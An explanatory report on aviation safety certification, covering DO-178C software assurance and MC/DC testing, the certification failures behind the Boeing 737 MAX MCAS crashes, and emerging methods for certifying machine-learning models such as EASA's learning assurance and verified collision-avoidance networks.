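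Manufacturers assign a level to each function of the aircraft, such as controlling the elevator, and to each piece of software or electronic hardware that performs it. According to the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the manufacturer must propose and justify these levels in its certification plan, and the FAA must agree to them.

The elevator software is level A because losing control of the elevator is catastrophic. For equipment failures, the elevator as a whole has to meet a limit of less than one in a billion hours. Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for the software, so they put it through the most demanding development process instead and do not claim that it meets the limit.

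### What software developers must do

The standard for that process is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent document. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping, and developers must produce evidence that they have met each objective that applies at their software's level. It does not tell them which programming language to use or how to organise their teams.

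The first three columns below use the count from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. The last column shows what each level adds to how tests are measured.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition within a decision |
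| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of a decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its top-level requirements. At level C, they also have to check the detailed design and the code. From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that need independence rises from 8 to 33.

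Independence in DO-178C means someone other than the author does the checking. An engineer who misunderstood something when writing a requirement or a piece of code is likely to repeat the misunderstanding when testing it. The checker can work for the same company, so this independence is much weaker than review by an outside body.

Developers must also make their work traceable by recording the links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the elevator software must give control to the second computer if that computer is healthy and either the first computer has reported a fault or the first computer's output disagrees with the pilot's command. An engineer must be able to trace this requirement up to the safety assessment that made it necessary, and down to particular lines of code and tests. A requirement with no test means the work is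 incomplete. Code with no requirement is also a warning, because nobody has explained why it is on the aircraft or considered what it might do.

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Engineers call this structural coverage. The strictest form, which applies to level A, is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The takeover requirement has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

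| Test | Second computer healthy? | First computer reports a fault? | Output disagrees with command? | Second computer takes control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the second computer is healthy, and they have different outcomes, which shows that this condition matters. In the same way, tests 1 and 3 show that the fault report matters, and tests 3 and 4 show that the disagreement does.

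Less strict coverage would need fewer tests. Test 1 alone might run every statement, which would satisfy level C for this code. Tests 1 and 2 produce both possible outcomes, which would satisfy level B. But if the programmer had accidentally reversed the check for disagreement, so that the program treated agreement as a problem, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, while tests 3 and 4 would fail and expose the mistake.

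MC/DC is a compromise between weak and exhaustive testing. A developer could easily test all eight combinations of three conditions. Twenty conditions have more than a million combinations, but MC/DC might need only 21 tests.

MC/DC can miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place, so that a disagreement made the second computer take control even if it was not healthy. All four tests would still pass and achieve full MC/DC. Only a test with an unhealthy second computer and a disagreement would reveal the problem. MC/DC also depends on having the right requirements, because if the engineers forgot a situation, there may be neither code for it nor a test of it. MC/DC suits programs made of explicit decisions that an engineer can read, which is one reason it does not fit trained models.

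### The finding of compliance

The manufacturer must show through analysis and testing that the aircraft complies with the rule. The authority then decides whether it does, which the FAA calls a finding of compliance. The manufacturer and the authority start talking long before that decision, because the manufacturer could otherwise waste years on a method that the authority will not accept.

The manufacturer typically submits a description of each system's functions and boundaries, a list of its parts, and its failure conditions with their severity and likelihood. It also has to explain why it graded each condition as it did, where its failure rates came from, what precautions it took against failures with a shared cause, and which actions by the crew or mechanics the design relies on. A reviewer can then challenge a particular assumption without having to accept or reject the whole analysis.

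The FAA regards a calculated failure rate below the limit as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that the design complies. If experience shows that a supposedly one-in-a-billion failure can happen, the manufacturer cannot rely on the calculation. This makes the numbers harder to exploit than if meeting the limit guaranteed approval.

Manufacturers also have some freedom in how they comply. DO-178C is not compulsory, but the FAA's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), requires a manufacturer that uses the FAA's method to follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's matching guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), similarly allows an alternative method only if it provides an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. If a design has a novel feature that the existing rules did not anticipate, the FAA can write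 special conditions for that design.

Obligations continue after approval. If the safety assessment assumed that mechanics would check the backup computer every ten hours, that check can become mandatory maintenance. If the manufacturer later changes the elevator system, it must at least review how the change affects the original assessment. A small change may need only a short statement that the old analysis still applies, while a large one may need a new analysis.

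### Does a rigorous process make software reliable?

The main criticism of this approach is that there is little evidence of how many mistakes each objective prevents, or of how often software fails after developers have met every objective. Clear requirements, independent checks and thorough tests do plausibly lead to fewer mistakes.

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition (level A) is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one (level B). Yet level A adds only two objectives, MC/DC and a check on any machine code that developers cannot trace to the source code, and requires independence for another 12. These additions may well be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they make software 100 times more reliable, and DO-178C does not claim that they do.

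The standard also doesn't give a full argument for why the objectives it sets for developers are adequate. In the NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway began to reconstruct that argument as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Writing the argument down would let critics question individual steps. It would also help people adapting the standard understand what purpose an objective serves before they drop or replace it.

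Defenders of DO-178 can point to its safety record. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. Airliners have depended on such software for decades, so if the process regularly let dangerous mistakes through, there would probably have been crashes by now.

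This is strong evidence that something in aviation works, but weaker evidence for DO-178C in particular. The software flies on aircraft with backup systems, trained pilots and regular maintenance, any of which may stop a software mistake from becoming a crash. There is also no comparison group, because airlines don't fly similar aircraft with software from a less rigorous process. And the claim covers only failures of the software itself, so it leaves out accidents such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its designers had specified but the specification was dangerous.

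The record is therefore better evidence for the whole arrangement than for any one part. An AI company that adopted the 71 objectives without the hazard assessment, the backup systems or the outside authority could not expect the same results.

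## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about certification?

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had assessed the plane's hazards and agreed to follow the industry standard for aircraft development. Two of the planes then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

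The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest account of how this software passed certification. The FAA commissioned it from a panel of FAA staff and representatives of NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

### The two crashes

The MAX was an update of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines saved fuel, but in some manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose further when it was already raised. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

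MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric switches that adjust the stabilizer, but it started again a few seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

In October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stabilizer repeatedly moved by itself. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain cut the electric power to the stabilizer, and the movements stopped. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the movements resumed, and he cut it again for the rest of the flight. Afterwards he reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but not that he had needed to cut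 the power.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, so simply comparing the two would have revealed a problem. The pilots cut power to the stabilizer, as the Lion Air captain had, but then could not adjust it by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the hand wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabilizer moves further from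 its proper position.

### How Boeing graded the hazard

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. They graded this as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. If they had graded it as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have prevented Boeing from making MCAS depend on one sensor.

The hazardous condition had the usual limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only one thousandth of the time, and included that fraction in its calculation. The system itself then had to meet a much easier limit:

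10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

By this calculation, MCAS could activate by mistake as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the figure of one thousandth was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating the probability of failures.

The grades also depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would need one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move:

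0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome a movement of that size without difficulty. It had taken the four seconds from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The panel found no studies to support the figure. The three-second reaction time dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

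Boeing also had its own evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in one test, a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result described as "catastrophic".

A false sensor reading also set off other alarms, which made MCAS harder to notice. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, ran for about 96 minutes. Boeing's analysis did not adequately account for such distractions, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong.

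### The change that escaped reassessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. The maximum stabilizer movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, the larger movement took about nine seconds, more than twice as long as Boeing expected pilots to take to respond.

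The safety assessment of the MCAS flight-control software covered Revision C of its requirements, which included only high-speed flight. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it thought the existing assessment was enough. It also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. If the crew did not, each activation would start from where the previous one had left the stabilizer.

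Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed the danger for another reason. Engineers had studied the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so they did not revise the analysis when they added it. They had not examined a false reading from one sensor alone, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

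The rule for updated aircraft left another gap. A manufacturer has to assess the parts it changes and any other parts those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment even though they affected MCAS. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and it recommended extending the rule to parts that affect the changed ones.

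A similar gap could appear when an AI developer connects a tested model to an older database. Even if the database hasn't changed, an error in it could now make the model do something harmful.

### How delegation worked

The FAA authorises manufacturers to make some findings of compliance on its behalf, through employees who remain on the company's payroll. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way because manufacturers have specialists who know the design, and a regulator would struggle to employ enough of them.

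Boeing's delegated organisation, which did certification work on the FAA's behalf, had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, who had to check Boeing's work and make the remaining findings themselves across five families of aircraft. The FAA first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and added more as the project went on. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too.

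The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator understands the design and supervises the work. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans were adequate. The panel believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though nobody can confirm this.

The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA had found the same problem in its own interviews. Employees with a concern first had to try to resolve it within Boeing, and the panel worried that they might fear reprisals for going directly to the FAA. AI developers who assess their own models can face the same conflict of interest.

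Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make the MAX seem as similar as possible to the previous 737, because airlines wanted to avoid paying to retrain pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The FAA raised concerns that the many small differences between the two models might together require more training. Boeing replied that the FAA had never asked for this in similar projects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

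In early 2016, around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual. As a result, the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the system.

Investigators differ on how deliberate this was. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information was scattered across documents and reached separate groups of staff. A House report written by Democratic staff described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so those two employees acted deliberately, but poor communication also contributed.

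### Did the software fail?

The claim that no airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of certified software still holds after the MAX crashes, but only because MCAS did what its developers had specified. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabilizer, and it did so again when the reading stayed high. The fatal mistake was in the requirements, which allowed one sensor to trigger repeated movements of the stabilizer.

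A test that fed MCAS a high angle-of-attack reading and checked that the nose went down would have passed, so verification could succeed even though validation had failed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded, however, that MCAS did not meet some of Boeing's broader design requirements, including that it not interfere with the pilots' recovery from a dive. The code could match its detailed specification even though the aircraft did not do what Boeing had intended.

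The safety record therefore supports a narrower claim, that developers who follow the standard are good at turning requirements into code. This is less encouraging for AI developers, because many of them have yet to work out the right requirements.

### Did certification fail, or did Boeing depart from it?

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that this made matters worse, because if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulations themselves were at fault. Good evidence supports this view. Boeing followed the rule for updated aircraft, and the four-second response time came from FAA guidance. The FAA was also still using old guidance on safety assessment. An advisory group had recommended a replacement in 2001, but the FAA did not complete that reform until 2024.

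There is also good evidence that Boeing departed from the process. Its own instructions required engineers to try to remove a hazard through design before relying on pilots to handle it, but with MCAS the engineers relied on pilots from the start. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many places where Boeing's process did not meet the development standard the company had agreed to follow. Boeing also never assessed MCAS under the rule that trained crews must be able to use an aircraft's equipment safely.

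If Boeing had updated its safety assessment after Revision D but kept the four-second assumption, it might still have graded a false activation as less than catastrophic and continued to use one sensor. Better compliance might therefore not have been enough. But if Boeing had followed its own design instructions, or told the FAA about the pilot who took ten seconds, someone would probably have insisted on comparing the two sensors. The certification process had the right tools to prevent the crashes, but it relied too heavily on Boeing to use them properly and report what it found.

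Some investigators also gave the crews and airlines part of the responsibility. KNKT listed the reliance on one sensor as just one of nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed MCAS alone in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed and argued that the crew's handling of the emergency was also a cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. These are fair criticisms of the Ethiopian report, but they do not excuse the certification, which had relied on ordinary crews to respond correctly.

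### Repairs and reform

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying, even though one of its analyses estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the Ethiopian crash. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24.

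In its review of the repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree too much. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must now train for MCAS in a simulator. The aircraft always had two sensors, so Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare them before the fatal crashes.

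Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical systems. These reforms address many of the causes of the crashes, but they still allow the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, and they depend on the FAA having enough experts to question what a company tells it.

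### Who was held responsible?

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, over the objections of many victims' families.

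Boeing paid heavily and dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in 2019, but no court convicted anyone for the decisions that led to the crashes. The only person to face criminal charges was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Pressure to certify faster

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts that held the panel and not put them back. This was a manufacturing error, so even a perfect assessment of the design would not have prevented it. Besides assessing the design, the FAA has to check that the company builds each aircraft to the approved design.

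The FAA is now under pressure to certify aircraft faster. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* that the MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX, was certified in August 2026 after more than eight years. The following month, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for a quicker process, warning that the United States could fall behind China. The FAA had already proposed in June to write its most common exemptions and special conditions into the standing rules, a change it expects to cut costs and delays while maintaining or improving safety.

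Some of this could make certification better as well as faster, since outdated rules and case-by-case negotiation contributed to the problems with the MAX. But the FAA might also save time by looking less closely at late design changes, which would be dangerous. Boeing made MCAS far more powerful during flight testing, after it had done most of its safety analysis.

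## Can a machine-learning model be certified like flight software?

MCAS was conventional software, so investigators could find the written requirement that let one sensor move the stabilizer. If an aircraft crashed because a machine-learning model misread a camera image, there might be no such requirement. Engineers give a training program many examples, and the program adjusts the model until its answers match them closely enough, without anyone writing down how the model should reach those answers.

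Regulators in Europe and the United States expect to approve trained models for less critical functions first, using new kinds of evidence where the usual kinds don't work. They have not yet agreed on a method for the most critical functions.

### What breaks

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long calculations made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training, then adds up the results and passes the total on. In a common design, it passes on zero if the total is negative.

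Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. EASA has studied a similar system with the company Daedalean. Much of the usual certification process still works. Engineers can state how accurately the system must locate the runway and grade how serious a wrong position would be, because neither task depends on how the network works inside.

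Under DO-178C, the software standard, developers write detailed requirements and trace each one to particular lines of code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that they can't do this with a trained model because the most detailed description of what the network does is the network itself, which may have thousands of weights. If one weight is 0.37, nobody can say which requirement it serves or what would go wrong if it were 0.38.

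Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, also stops being useful for a neural network. The program that runs the network is short, because the same few lines multiply and add for every unit. The only decision in the code is whether a unit's total is negative. One test image will usually run every line and produce both outcomes of that decision, which is enough for full MC/DC, the strictest form of coverage. Developers could therefore meet the level A measure without learning whether the network can find a runway in fog.

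They could instead try to test every combination of on and off units. But a small network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), so they could test only a tiny fraction.

Another problem is that a small change in the input can change a network's answer unexpectedly. In a conventional program, engineers can see where the behaviour changes, for example at a particular altitude, and test just above and below it. A network's boundaries come out of training, and nobody knows where they all are. Two pictures that look the same to a pilot may fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so a correct answer for one doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the other. This also makes failure modes and effects analysis harder. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify the ways a trained model could misbehave.

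The main difficulty is predicting what a machine-learning model will do with an input that engineers haven't tried. Descriptions of AI often suggest that the main difficulty is randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing a European standard for AI in aviation, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. However, a network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same input.

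The FAA therefore splits the problem in two. A trained model is a mathematical function. Developers can use conventional methods to show that the aircraft's computer calculates this function correctly, but they need new methods to show that the function is the right one.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's new method, learning assurance, covers a model's data, its training, and its performance on new inputs. The agency described it in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in 2024. The ordinary development process looks like a V, and EASA's version looks like a W because it joins two Vs. The first V ends with a verified model on the developers' computers, and the second ends with a verified model on the aircraft's computer.

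Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. For the runway network, these might include daylight, paved runways, distances up to five kilometres and a certain range of camera angles. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes some definitions of this domain that cover only the permitted values of the model's inputs and others that add weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. The first kind is easier to check, but a team using it might never consider the effect of a low sun on the camera.

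The next step is to write requirements for the data. Every picture needs a known source and an accurate label showing where the runway is. The collection must also be complete, meaning it covers the operational design domain, and representative, meaning its pictures resemble what the camera will see in service. Completeness is hard to achieve. If eight conditions matter and each has five levels, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A million pictures could still miss many of them, especially if most came from a few sunny airports.

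These data requirements partly replace the detailed software requirements that developers can no longer write. If the training data has no pictures of wet runways, the network is not trained to recognise them.

Developers then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. "Validation" here differs from its usual meaning in engineering. They keep the third set, the test set, out of training altogether.

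Before training, the developers choose the network's structure, the training method and the measures of success, and they record the software and hardware they use so that others can reproduce the result. They need a network flexible enough to find real patterns, but one that is too flexible can memorise its training pictures and do badly on new ones.

After training, developers use the test set to verify that the model meets its requirements. They check that small changes to a picture don't cause large changes in the answer, and that the model copes with unusual conditions. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data it learned from. This is one of the weakest points in the method because, according to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that the limits statistical theory provides are usually too loose to be useful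 for large networks. How much ordinary testing can make up for these loose limits is a separate statistical question.

The second V starts with implementation. A flight computer often has less memory than the computers used for training, so engineers may round the model's weights or remove some of its units. This changes the model's function slightly, so they have to repeat the main checks on the converted model, running on the flight hardware.

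Finally, an independent reviewer examines the data and the training, checking, for example, that no test pictures were included in the training set, which would inflate the test results. The developers can then return to the ordinary process and verify the whole system.

Learning assurance is more demanding than the way most companies develop AI, and it gives regulators specific things to inspect. But like DO-178C, it relies on the quality of the process and doesn't produce a failure rate for the model, and it lacks the decades of safe flying that support DO-178C. EASA said its concept paper was not yet definitive guidance and following it would not guarantee approval. The agency has also funded research into how developers could measure whether data are complete and models are robust. The National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems also treated much of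 this as a subject for research.

### Frozen models and less critical functions

The 2024 concept paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. A model that kept learning in service could change after the regulator had examined it, and the evidence would then describe an earlier version. Manufacturers can still collect data in service and train a new version on the ground, but they have to put that version through assurance again, because retraining can change every weight and the old test results may no longer apply.

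EASA also expected to keep trained models out of software at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, until it had more experience. On an airliner, this excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that for many light aircraft, software whose failure would be catastrophic may need only level C. A runway-finding network might therefore be acceptable on a light aircraft years before it is acceptable on an airliner, even if its failure could cause a fatal crash on either.

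EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement. This scale is separate from criticality, because a Level 1 system that only gives advice could still be dangerous if a pilot has no time to question it.

The 2024 paper covered Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules). The comment period closed in August.

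### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The agency expects its existing safety rules to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards and don't specify the technology. It still wants new guidance on how to comply with them. It thinks learning AI may need new rules, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and has made this a lower priority.

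The FAA wants companies to start where mistakes matter least, and suggests small drones, experimental aircraft, and functions on other aircraft whose failure would have only minor effects. Its engineers agree with each company on the evidence for each project, and the agency plans to turn what they learn into general guidance. In 2024 it thought regulators might have a shared method for highly critical learned AI between 2027 and 2029. It set no date for the advisory circulars that would tell manufacturers how to comply.

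This gradual approach is sensible, but experience with minor functions may be weak evidence about critical ones. A thousand drones could fly for years without anyone learning whether a model fails once in a million hours or once in a billion.

The FAA also tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person. The agency says an AI system can't be a copilot, because a pilot who thinks of it as one may expect it to fail in the ways a human would. It also says the system can't be accountable, and its roadmap assigns responsibility to the people who design and maintain the system, unless the law provides otherwise. Many AI ethics codes don't specify who is responsible.

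### The unfinished standard

Manufacturers still need a detailed standard that does for trained models what DO-178C does for conventional software. In June 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to write one, through SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114. The standard will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324.

The groups published a list of problems with the existing standards in 2020 and a set of definitions in 2024. EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and received many comments from across the industry. At the time, it aimed to publish the standard in the third quarter of 2026, but its web page for the group lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

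The standard's title has narrowed from aeronautical products "implementing AI" in the 2025 draft to machine learning only. EUROCAE plans to publish worked examples, supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may not have them.

Meanwhile, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 that refer to the draft standard. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements as developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne.

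Existing regulatory approvals are harder to establish. In 2024 the FAA had many applications of machine learning under review. In September 2026 EASA (2026) described the industry as exploring AI that assists pilots. In these accounts, neither agency named a neural network approved for a critical flight function. Researchers have shown that a network for recognising runway signs could meet the existing requirements for level C, but this demonstration was not an approval.

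The FAA also gives ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, as an example of machine learning in aviation, though it is one only in a broad sense. A computer worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a fixed table that engineers can inspect. Researchers have since tried to replace the table with neural networks, which have become a common test case for whether a network can be safe enough for a critical function.

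### Proving what a network will do

Most airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xa is its intended replacement, and ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turns. To create them, developers modeled encounters between aircraft mathematically, including the probability of each possible next event. A computer then scored every possible piece of advice in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and chooses the advice with the highest score.

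The scores take up too much memory. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes and that even a greatly reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores can be far smaller, but it makes some mistakes, and a mistake could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

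One way to deal with this is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a range. A network with a single unit shows how it works. Suppose the unit doubles its input x, subtracts 1, and passes on zero if the result is negative. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. There are only two cases:

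- If x is less than 0.5, the total is negative, so the output is 0.
- If x is 0.5 or more, the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The property holds for every value of x in the range, including values nobody has tested, so no amount of testing could establish it.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so ten units have up to 1,024. Reluplex, a verification program from 2017, rules out many cases without examining them one by one. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching, and within a certain range of distances.

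Reluplex's running time still grows exponentially with network size, so it suits small networks and limited ranges of inputs. Newer methods can handle larger networks by using approximations, but may then fail to determine whether a property holds. According to Christensen and colleagues, a 2023 comparison of methods for collision avoidance found none that could both handle large networks and always give an answer.

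Even a successful proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. A network could have all ten and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. Researchers have gone further with simplified versions of the system, proving that aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid each other. These proofs depend on how accurately the researchers described the aircraft's movements.

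Formal verification would help much less with the runway camera. Engineers can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of all the pictures that contain a runway. Engineers could prove that slightly brightening one picture doesn't change the network's answer, but not that the network finds runways.

### Putting a safety net around the network

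Christensen and colleagues instead let the network make mistakes, found all of them in advance and stored the right answers separately. They call this combination a safety net.

The researchers used two simplified, openly available systems based on early versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Each has a table that gives the known best answer for every point on a grid of possible situations. The researchers trained 40 small networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS, then ran them on every grid point. Wherever a network disagreed with the table, they added the correct answer to a list of exceptions. In use, the system checks this list first and relies on the network only if the situation is not there.

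| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks alone would give the wrong answer at about 800,000 grid points, but with the list, the system agrees with the original table at every point. A better network shortens the list but doesn't make the system more accurate, because even a very poor network would be safe with a long enough list.

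This avoids the hardest part of learning assurance. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but was reasonable here because the data included every situation on the grid, leaving no new ones to test. They argue that their safety nets therefore meet EASA's objectives for verifying a model and for its performance on new data.

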